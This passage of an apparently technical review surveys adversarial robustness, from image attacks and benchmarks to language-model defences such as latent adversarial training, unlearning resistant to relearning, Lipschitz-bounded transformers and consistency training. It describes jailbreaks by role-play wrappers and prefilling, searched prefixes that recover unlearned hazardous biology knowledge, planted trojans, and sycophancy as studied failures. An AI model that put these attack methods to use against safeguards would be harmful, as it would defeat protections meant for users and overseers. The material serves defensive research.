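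The last three rows give results for training methods that assume the defender knows all three norms. MAX training builds one adversarial example per norm and trains on the most damaging, while AVG trains on all of them. MSD (multi steepest descent) runs a single search that, at each step, computes one candidate move per norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. MSD reaches 47.0% accuracy against the three norms together, almost 20 points more than the best network trained on one norm.

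Jin and Rinard's training on random corners carried over to ℓ2 attacks about as well as ℓ∞ adversarial training did.

### Changes that are large in every norm

Many changes that people barely care about are far larger than these budgets. The table gives rough sizes for three such changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

| Change | Largest change to one value | ℓ2 length | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise red by 0.1 everywhere | 26/255 | 3.2 | 102 |
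| Cover a 5 × 5 square, changing each value by 0.5 | 128/255 | 4.3 | 38 |
| Rotate slightly, changing a tenth of the values by 0.3 | 77/255 | 5.3 | 92 |
| Usual budget in that norm | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |

A Lipschitz limit gives almost no guarantee against changes this large. With a 1-Lipschitz network, the red tint could close a gap of up to √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5, between the top two scores, whereas a certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of only 0.20.

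This doesn't prove that the tint will fool the network. A classifier can ignore colour for reasons unrelated to its Lipschitz constant, for example because it saw many differently coloured images in training. But smoothness penalties, whether on slopes or on responses to pixel noise, don't train it to do this, because they flatten the output over a short distance in all directions, and withstanding tints requires the output to stay constant over a long distance in a few particular directions.

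Flattening the network further would not solve this, because some changes of the same size can alter what the picture shows. Changing 300 colour values by 0.3 each also gives an ℓ2 length of about 5.2, which might be enough on such a small picture to redraw a cat's head as a dog's.

### When stability becomes a mistake

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) developed this objection in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose people read one image as a 3 and another as an 8, and the two are less than ε apart. A classifier that is correct on the 3 and stable within ε of it must also call the 8 a 3. No training method can avoid this error, because it follows from the stability requirement.

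Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered MNIST digits within the usual perturbation budgets so that human labellers read a different digit. Robust networks, including some with certificates, often kept the original label. In such cases the certificate is valid, but the label it guarantees is wrong. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse at classifying these altered digits.

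The ℓ1 budget of 10 that Maini and colleagues used on MNIST lets an attacker turn ten black pixels white, which on a 28 × 28 grid may be enough to close the gap in a 5 and make it a 6. The usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is much too small to change what people see, but enlarging the radius to cover tints and rotations could allow such changes.

### Snow, wood grain and coloured polygons

To test robustness outside norm balls, Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a suite of attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. Each attack is a differentiable function A(x, δ) that applies a visual effect to the image x, where δ contains the effect's settings. PGD adjusts these settings within a budget, just as it would pixels. The Snow attack, for example, controls the brightness of individual snowflakes. In the first version of the suite, faint flakes chosen by PGD did more damage than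 heavy random snowfall, so random weather effects, like random pixel noise, are a poor test of the worst case.

The current version, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has eight main attacks:

- JPEG perturbs the frequency coefficients that image compression uses.
- Elastic warps the image.
- Wood overlays rings made from sine waves.
- Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts their colour channels.
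- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel averages the colours within blocks.
- Snow adds snowflakes.
- Gabor covers parts of the image with a striped noise pattern.

The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a study with human participants to check that the images keep their meaning at this strength.

The table gives accuracies on ImageNet. CutMix is a training method that pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are large modern networks with no adversarial training.

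| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, CutMix | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | ConvNeXt-V2-large | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 78.6 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 17.9 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 15.5 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 2.5 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
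| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 3.0 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
| UA2 (average of the eight) | 1.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because it scores 13.9%, against 10.0% for ℓ∞ training. The whole difference comes from the JPEG attack, which spreads small changes over the image much as an ordinary pixel attack does. On the other seven attacks, both networks average a little over 10%.

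Adversarial training improves robustness to some very different changes, raising accuracy under Snow from almost zero to about 15%. It barely helps against Kaleidoscope, as we would expect from the argument about large changes, because Kaleidoscope's polygons replace whole regions of the image.

A network can have some robustness to unseen attacks without being robust to ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 reduces ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy to 0.0%, yet its UA2 score is higher than that of either adversarially trained ResNet. ConvNeXt-V2 is a much larger network trained on far more images, so the comparison doesn't show that its training method is better. Adversarial training helps large networks too, since an ℓ∞-trained vision transformer reaches a UA2 score of 25.8%.

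Increasing robustness in the training norm can reduce robustness to other attacks. The first version of ImageNet-UA scored each network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy reached by networks trained against that attack, then averaged the scores over six attacks. Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the score under ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average on the six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A designer who tunes a norm-matched gradient penalty or Lipschitz bound using only accuracy under attacks in that norm might not notice a similar loss.

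The same version included training methods that use no attacks. Adding Gaussian noise to small patches of the training images raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 16.2, although its score under the Snow attack fell slightly. AugMix, which blends random alterations of each image, reached 23.2. The best ℓ2 adversarial training reached 50.7, but on a network trained with 100 classes instead of 1,000. In the current version, AugMix combined with another augmentation method raised UA2 only from 1.0% to 1.8%, so the earlier gain may not carry over to the newer attacks.

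Augmentation seems more useful with adversarial training than alone. On a CIFAR-10 version of the suite, PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, scored 15.0% on its own. Adding it to ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255 raised the score from 41.4% to 47.4%.

### A ranking over 180 attacks

The most direct evidence about an attack-free method comes from Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types include the three norms, ReColor, which maps colours to other colours, and StAdv, which shifts pixels by small distances. For each attack P, the benchmark compares a network h with a ResNet-18 trained on that very attack:

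CR(h, P) = 100 × accuracy of h under P / accuracy of the specialist under P

One leaderboard ranks networks by the average of this ratio and another by its lowest value.

A network trained on all three norms with extra data has the highest average, 67.76. Jin and Rinard's network ranks fourth or fifth, ahead of every ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks and ahead of MAX, AVG and MSD training. Dai and colleagues call Jin and Rinard's method the only defence they know of that uses no knowledge of the test attacks, though it draws its random corners from an ℓ∞ box of 8/255.

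The tested network's clean accuracy of 72.14% is close to that of Jin and Rinard's September version, so the benchmark probably tested that version rather than the March one, which AutoAttack broke. But the benchmark used only gradient-based attacks, and nobody seems to have used gradient-free attacks to check the network's robustness to recolouring or warping.

The scoring may also favour this kind of network. Many of the 180 attacks are very strong, with ℓ∞ budgets up to about 24/255, and even specialists do poorly against those. Because the score is a ratio, a few points of accuracy under a strong attack count for as much as many points under a mild one. This benefits a network that gives up clean accuracy for stability, but a user who expects mild attacks may prefer to give up some stability for clean accuracy.

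Every network fails in the worst case. The best score is 3.30, and Jin and Rinard's network is third with 2.47. A network that always gave the same answer would score at least 10, because it would be right on 10% of the test images under any attack. The differences among the leaders therefore matter little in practice. Warping is the hardest change to defend against. Averaged over attack strengths, the best network scores only 38.48 under Elastic attacks and 50.35 under StAdv.

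Extra training data and larger models help within one norm but don't reliably help against other kinds of attack. In one experiment, adding a million generated images to training raised the average score to 69.14 but left the worst case about the same. Small ResNets generally did better than large ones.

### Training on what looks similar

Two of the top three in the worst-case ranking use perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. It replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS, a distance designed to match human perception. LPIPS measures how far apart two images' internal activations are in a trained network such as AlexNet. The attack searches for a misclassified image within a given LPIPS distance of the original, and the model is then trained on the images it finds.

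A mild tint or a small shift can change many pixels a lot while changing these activations only a little. The allowed set therefore includes many changes that an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball leaves out. On the 100-class ImageNet-UA tests, perceptual training scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained against norm-bounded attacks.

Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS attack is stronger than all the others in Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's tests and contains a large part of them. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from training on a wider set of perturbations that already includes most of the test attacks. This is still useful to a defender, but it differs from robustness to perturbations outside that set.

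Dai and colleagues' own method, variation regularisation, aims to make robustness extend beyond the training set. Write the network as a feature extractor h followed by a final classifier. The variation of h over a threat model N is the average over images of the largest distance between the features of two allowed alterations:

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Training adds the variation over the known threat model S to the adversarial loss. Jin and Rinard's output penalty resembles this term but takes less computation, since it compares the outputs at two random points of the box instead of searching for the two points whose outputs differ most.

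The justification is a bound on how much the loss can grow when the attacker has a larger threat model T that contains S. For a given image, take the worst alteration in T and the worst in S. Both lie in T, so their features differ by at most the largest distance over T. If the loss has Lipschitz constant ρ and the final classifier σ, averaging over images gives

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

where L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models.

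The bound assumes that T contains S, but it can also be applied to attacks that do not include all of S. If the real attacker can only rotate images, T can be the set of rotations together with S. The loss under rotations alone is no larger than the loss under T, so the bound holds for it too.

A bigger difficulty is that V(h, T) depends on the unknown threat model. Dai and colleagues assume an "expansion function" that bounds the variation over T in terms of the variation over S. This is easy for linear features and ℓ2 balls, because doubling the radius exactly doubles the variation. But a deep network's features can stay constant throughout S and change abruptly just outside it. There is also no general reason why low variation under small pixel changes should imply low variation under rotations. The theorem shows that a defender would need to control the variation over T, but evidence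 that training does so has to come from experiments.

In the ImageNet-UA tests, variation regularisation raised perceptual training's score from 26.2% to 29.5%, but both methods still search for attacks during training.

### Random penalties and successive attacks

A defender may also expect new attacks and plan to update the network for each one. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) start with adversarial training against one attack, then briefly train the network further on each new one. To preserve its earlier robustness, they penalise the largest distance between the class scores of a clean image and those of an attacked copy.

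Their bound compares any two attacks, with allowed sets C₁ and C₂, even if neither contains the other:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of ( max over C₁ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ + max over C₂ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ) + D

Here h gives the class scores, M is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. The proof compares one attacked image with the clean image, then the clean image with the other attacked image. The theorem needs a loss that is both bounded and Lipschitz. Ordinary cross-entropy is unbounded, and the error rate, which the paper mentions as the bounded quantity of interest, is not Lipschitz because it jumps at the decision boundary. A capped cross-entropy would meet both conditions. As before, the trainer cannot compute the term for the unseen attack.

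Dai and colleagues also tried a penalty that takes less compute, which measures how much class scores change under random pixel noise. They added it to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested the networks against 12 attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA. The "other nine" column below averages their results for the attacks not listed separately.

| Training | Clean (%) | Attack used in training | StAdv | ReColor | Other nine |
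|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, no penalty | 91.1 | 70.0 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 47.4 |
| ℓ2, uniform noise | 88.3 | 66.7 | 26.2 | 60.2 | 48.5 |
| ℓ2, Gaussian noise | 86.9 | 68.2 | 16.5 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| ℓ2, searched penalty | 89.6 | 70.3 | 17.4 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| ℓ∞, no penalty | 85.5 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 52.3 |
| ℓ∞, uniform noise | 78.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 51.9 |
| ℓ∞, Gaussian noise | 80.7 | 46.1 | 34.6 | 70.5 | 52.6 |
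| ℓ∞, searched penalty | 83.2 | 51.5 | 19.5 | 61.0 | 52.0 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that even random noise improves robustness to unforeseen attacks. The gains on StAdv and ReColor are large and seem to contradict the expectation that pixel smoothness does little against spatial shifts and colour changes. On the other nine attacks, however, the noise penalties change the average by −0.4 to +2.5 points, and they reduce accuracy on clean images and under the training attack.

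The way StAdv and ReColor work may explain part of this. According to *MultiRobustBench*, both minimise an adversarial term based on the class scores plus a fixed multiple of a term that keeps the change smooth. Penalising differences between class scores tends to make all the scores smaller. This shrinks the adversarial term, so smoothness has more influence on the search, which may then miss adversarial examples. Multiplying the scores by a constant before the attack, which doesn't change the model's predictions, would show how much of the gain is real.

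Random noise is also a poor penalty for the later updates. For many pairs of attacks, it lowered the share of images classified correctly under both the old and the new attack, whereas the searched penalty usually raised it. In one sequence, a network trained against ℓ2 attacks had 69.7% accuracy under them, which fell to 45.5% after further training on StAdv alone. With the searched penalty in both stages, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

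After successive updates for four attacks (ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor), the regularised network withstood all four on 34.9% of images. Training from scratch with the MAX method reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the successive updates. Training from scratch on one randomly chosen attack per batch took only 13 hours and reached 30.8%. On the other two datasets, training from scratch did better than successive updates. The main advantage of updating is speed when a new attack is discovered, since one update took about three hours.

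### Which attack-free methods have faced these tests

Jin and Rinard's network is the only one in *MultiRobustBench* trained with a stability penalty and no attacks. The published results for ImageNet-UA cover patch noise and several kinds of augmentation. The 2025 experiments added random penalties to adversarial training, so they don't show what such penalties achieve alone.

Neither benchmark reports results for stability training, fixed noisy copies, Jacobian penalties, input-gradient penalties or networks built with a Lipschitz bound. *MultiRobustBench* also excludes randomised smoothing because it admits only networks with deterministic output. Claims about how these methods handle warping, recolouring or occlusion are therefore supported only by argument.

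The ImageNet transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty would be a good candidate for testing against other kinds of attack, because its published tests all use ℓ∞ budgets. An ordinary Swin-base network scores 0.0% under JPEG and 6.0% under Kaleidoscope. If the penalty acts like ℓ∞ adversarial training, the JPEG score should rise sharply and the Kaleidoscope score should hardly improve. A ConvNeXt-base trained adversarially at 4/255 fits that pattern, scoring 39.0% under JPEG and 2.5% under Kaleidoscope.

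## Noise and Lipschitz limits inside language models

An attacker can alter a picture slightly by changing a colour value by one step out of 255, but text has no such small steps. A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, the embedding, for each one. An attacker can swap one token for another, but no text corresponds to a point halfway between two embeddings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a twenty-token prompt has about 640,000 neighbours that differ in a single token, and some of them mean something quite different.

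In *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) give the example of "I am happy" and "I am sad". A program that identifies sentence structure should treat the two alike, but one that detects mood should not. How much change to a text a program should tolerate therefore depends on its task.

Jailbreaks fit pixel-style perturbation budgets even less well. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. One example in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) adds more than a hundred words. Such a prompt may share almost no wording with the training data, so it falls outside any small neighbourhood of a training prompt. Many defenders therefore perturb the model's embeddings, hidden activations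 or weights, which are continuous.

### What an edit-distance certificate covers

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Brau and colleagues define certificates for any distance between inputs, so in principle a certificate can guarantee that a classifier gives the same answer for every text within r edits of the input.

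Randomised smoothing can give such a guarantee if it deletes tokens at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose a filter for harmful prompts deletes each token with probability p, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many such copies. If an attacker makes r edits, then with probability at least pʳ the deletions remove every token the edits affected, leaving the same text as without the attack. The attack can therefore change a class's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ.

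If the winning class starts with 99% of the vote, it keeps its majority after r edits as long as pʳ is above 0.51, where p is the probability of deleting each token. Deleting 90% of the tokens therefore certifies robustness to six edits. Raising the rate to 99% certifies 66, but leaves the classifier about two tokens of a 200-token prompt.

A hundred-word wrapper, a translation or a thorough paraphrase usually lies far outside the certified radius. Yet even a radius of one edit includes the change from "I am happy" to "I am sad", which should change a mood classifier's answer. Sun and colleagues also note that smoothing guarantees for text depend strongly on the type of perturbation.

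### Searching for perturbations in a hidden layer

Latent adversarial training moves the attack from the input to the activations of a hidden layer. Let f compute those activations and g compute the output from them. Training then solves

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ) ]

PGD can search for δ here because activations, unlike tokens, vary continuously. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, hoped that training against such perturbations would protect against failures nobody had anticipated. They reasoned that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so a failure that is hard to trigger with a real input may be easier to trigger by perturbing activations. Some perturbed activations correspond to no possible input.

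They first planted eight trojans (hidden triggers that produce a chosen wrong output) in each model. They then trained the model further on clean data using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training (on embeddings when the input was text), or random perturbations of the hidden layer with the same norm as the latent attacks.

| Task | Model | Layer perturbed | Tests besides trojans |
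|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | last activations before pooling | 18 attacks from Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues' suite |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries | DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | misleading texts written by people |
| Generating text | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 of 32 | loss on undesirable text |

Casper and colleagues trained models with each method at several perturbation sizes and looked for the best trade-offs between clean performance and robustness. On images, latent adversarial training produced all of the best trade-offs. They measured improvement by the area under the trade-off curve. Latent adversarial training improved on this measure by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the unseen attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of a photograph, it improved by 1.5% more.

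The advantage was much smaller for language. In text classification it was 1.1% for the human-written attacks and 1.0% for trojans. In text generation, latent adversarial training removed trojans better than training with embedding attacks did on one dataset and worse on another, although the trojans were the same.

All these percentages compare latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training. Casper and colleagues give no such figure for the random control. On images, the searched perturbations beat the random ones throughout. In text classification, their advantage was limited to the more balanced trade-offs. The control is therefore clear evidence that searching helps on images, but only partial evidence that it helps on language.

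The control also compares random noise with worst-case perturbations of the same length, which puts noise at a disadvantage. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so by the square-root rule, random noise would have to be about 64 times as long as a worst-case perturbation to have the same effect.

The claim that the failures were unforeseen needs qualifying, because robustness results influenced the design even though no attack text entered training. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, and for text classification they used the same task for this comparison as for the main test. They also found that each of the three methods, including random noise, entrenched a trojan more deeply in Llama in some configurations.

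They did not test jailbreaks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version that directs the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. Its users must specify in advance which behaviours to prevent.

### Smoothing the weights so that forgotten knowledge stays forgotten

An attacker who can download a model can also change its weights. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, but a little further training on the removed material can restore it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treated this retraining as an adversarial attack on the weights and compared several ways of resisting it.

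Write ℓ(θ) for the forget loss, which is low when the model has lost the knowledge. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains on the worst change of length ρ to the weights. As with ℓ2 attacks on images, the resulting loss is to first order

ℓ(θ) + ρ ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖

The gradient penalty that Fan and colleagues tested adds this second term directly. Their curvature penalty resembles CURE, with slopes taken with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. Random smoothing averages the forget loss over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. By the same expansion that Bishop used for input noise, this average is approximately

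ℓ(θ) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the curvatures in all weight directions)

The slope term cancels out on average because random steps go uphill as often as downhill. An attacker who retrains the model goes uphill deliberately, so one would expect random smoothing to protect less well than SAM.

Fan and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small language model, with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The table gives the share of questions the model answers wrongly, so higher is better. Guessing among four options would give 75%. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. All rows use the same basic unlearning method.

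| Added smoothing | Before attack | 20 examples, 1 pass | 40 examples, 1 pass | 60 examples, 1 pass | 20 examples, 3 passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 57 | 39 | 37 | 37 | 44 |
| Random weight noise | 74 | 65 | 50 | 41 | 42 | 41 |
| Gradient penalty | 73 | 61 | 44 | 43 | 43 | 45 |
| Curvature penalty | 75 | 62 | 44 | 43 | 52 | 43 |
| Averaging weights over training | 74 | 69 | 45 | 40 | 43 | 46 |
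| SAM | 74 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 59 | 42 |

Random noise protects against a light attack and matches SAM at 40 examples. But after three passes over 20 examples, it is only 5 points better than no smoothing, compared with 22 points for SAM. The gradient penalty also falls well short of SAM in that test, although the two agree to first order. As with images, the first-order approximation leaves out what happens a short distance from the point where training measures the slope.

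None of the methods stops a determined attacker. With 60 examples, even the SAM model answers 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% without smoothing. Fan and colleagues found that SAM helped less when added to an unlearning method that changes only three of the model's 32 layers, and they point out that an attacker can retrain the whole network. After three passes, SAM raised the share of wrong answers from 36% to 41%. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same worst-case smoothing to models that handle images and text.

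### Why standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Language models pose a different problem for Lipschitz limits. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are networks built around attention layers. For each token, an attention layer takes a weighted average over the tokens in the text. It computes the weights from the products of pairs of token representations, so the representations determine both what the layer averages and the weights it uses.

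Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. The reason is visible when each token is a single number. For token i, the layer computes

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a xᵢ xⱼ)

where a is a fixed weight. If xᵢ = 0, all N tokens get equal weight and the output is their mean. The slope of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ is then

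a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/N

The slope has no upper limit because the variance has none. With a = 1 and tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the slope at the first token is 67. Raising that token from 0 to 0.1 moves most of the weight to the token at 10, and the output rises from 0 to about 5.8. Replacing 10 and −10 with 100 and −100 increases the slope to about 6,667.

A Lipschitz limit exists once the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) observes that this condition is easy to meet in practice because a model has a finite set of possible inputs. But this limit can be very large, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes that it grows with both the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

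Kim and colleagues therefore proposed an attention layer that weights tokens by the distance between them instead of by their dot product. The layer has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs if it uses the same matrix to compute queries and keys. For the ℓ∞ norm, the bound they prove grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

### Transformers trained under a limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept dot-product attention but controlled its inputs by limiting the size of the embeddings and, after every training step, the singular values of the weight matrices. They also scaled the dot products down more than usual, which gives the attention layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 if its inputs have norm 1.

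Ordinary transformers add each block's output to its input. Even if each block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and after 24 additions the bound is about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues instead took a weighted average of input and output, which keeps the bound at 1.

A small model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though they warn that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. The cost of a tight bound was much higher for a model with 145 million parameters trained on web text:

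| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy on the next token (%) | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Tight limit | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Loose limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |

The loosely limited model matched the baseline after training on four times as much text. Its Lipschitz bound is useless as a guarantee, but the small activations suggest that the bound greatly overestimates the model's sensitivity. Limiting the weights did help with stability, since the same design failed to train without those limits.

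Even the bound of 10 would guarantee little about altered prompts. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change to the input by the largest change at any one token position. Since the embeddings have norm at most 1, no change can be larger than 2, and the bound allows the output to move by up to 20. Replacing every word of a prompt can count as no larger a change than replacing one, so the bound can be the same for a typing error and a completely different request. The limits helped in their only test with adversarial examples, but that test used a small CIFAR-10 image network with 45% clean accuracy and provides no evidence about text.

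### Measuring distance inside the model

Knowledge continuity avoids having to define a distance between texts. Sun and colleagues measure how far apart two inputs are in a hidden layer, then compare that distance with the difference in the model's loss. For an input x with label y, the volatility at layer k is

σₖ(x, y) = E [ |L(x, y) − L(x′, y′)| / dₖ(x, x′) ]

The average runs over other examples (x′, y′) from the data, and dₖ is the distance between the two inputs' activations. If two examples have losses of 0.1 and 2.1, the ratio is 4 when their activations are 0.5 apart and 0.1 when they are 20 apart. A model is knowledge continuous at that layer when the average volatility over the data is below a chosen limit.

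Sun and colleagues prove that a low average limits the probability that a perturbation of a given size in the hidden layer causes a large change in loss. They also show that the condition need not reduce what a network can represent, and that in some continuous settings it is equivalent to a Lipschitz condition that holds on average. Researchers can therefore use it for both language and images, as a measurement and as a training penalty.

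However, the averaging is a weakness against attackers. Sun and colleagues deliberately let the measure ignore unusual inputs, because many strings of characters have no correct label, but a jailbreak is an unusual input that someone has searched for. The guarantee also concerns distance in the hidden layer, and a small edit to a prompt can move its activations a long way.

The definition also has a scaling loophole, similar to the one in gradient penalties. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every answer unchanged but cuts the volatility to a tenth. A training penalty based on this measure would need to keep the scale of the activations fixed.

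### Consistency training and new jailbreaks

Consistency training asks a model to treat a disguised request as it treats the plain one. Irpan and colleagues compared two versions. Output consistency trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the response it gave to the clean prompt. Activation consistency penalises

the average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h₀ is the original model's activation and h the activation of the model in training. The penalty applies only to the tokens at the end that both prompts have in common, because applying it to all positions made training unstable.

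This looks like Jin and Rinard's activation penalty, but the perturbation is a working jailbreak instead of random noise. Irpan and colleagues kept only training pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. Both versions therefore train on attack examples, though neither needs anyone to write the correct responses.

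The table gives their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attack success is the average over two test sets, and the last column covers harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation consistency | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| Output consistency | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 75.7 |

On one of the two test sets, output consistency lowered attack success from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test includes both jailbreaks seen in training and new ones, and the averages combine them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement extends to new jailbreaks.

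In a separate experiment on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion), matching outputs made the answers more consistent but pushed the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, so stable answers evidently don't require stable activations.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between kinds of attack more directly, by training Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, on one problem and testing it on others. The last column covers prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

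| Trained on | What training matches | Sycophancy (untrained = 1) | Jailbreak success (%) | Extra compliance due to prefilling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | – | 1.00 | 49 | 52 |
| Sycophancy | activations | 0.04 | 47 | 34 |
| Jailbreaks | outputs | 0.42 | 51 | 34 |
| Repeated rejection by the user | outputs | 0.94 | 87 | 40 |

The sycophancy row shows how well activation consistency worked against jailbreaks when training included none. Attack success fell by 2 points, too little to count as transfer. Even training on jailbreaks did not help this model on the jailbreak test, so Irpan and colleagues' large gains on Gemini may not extend to other models and training sets.

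The improvement is larger for prefilling, but the measure subtracts the model's compliance without an attack, so a model that complies more often without an attack can score better. Training the model to stay calm after repeated rejection raised jailbreak success to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

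Transfer within one kind of attack worked better. Biographical facts about a harmful historical figure can lead a model to adopt that person's identity. Training with two of the methods on facts about one figure stopped this for 43 others. But none of the methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it.

There is little direct evidence on training with noise but without attack examples. The closest test is by Fan and colleagues, whose unlearning methods used no adversarial prompts in training. They searched automatically for prefixes that would make the model reveal the removed biology knowledge. Against these prefixes, ordinary unlearning lost much of its effect, while unlearning with SAM or random weight noise lost none.

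This result is promising for random noise, but it comes from one gradient-based search method, and smoothing may have made the gradients less useful to the attacker. The model had also unlearned the topic, so the test does not show whether weight noise would make an ordinary chatbot's refusals hold up against jailbreaks written by people.
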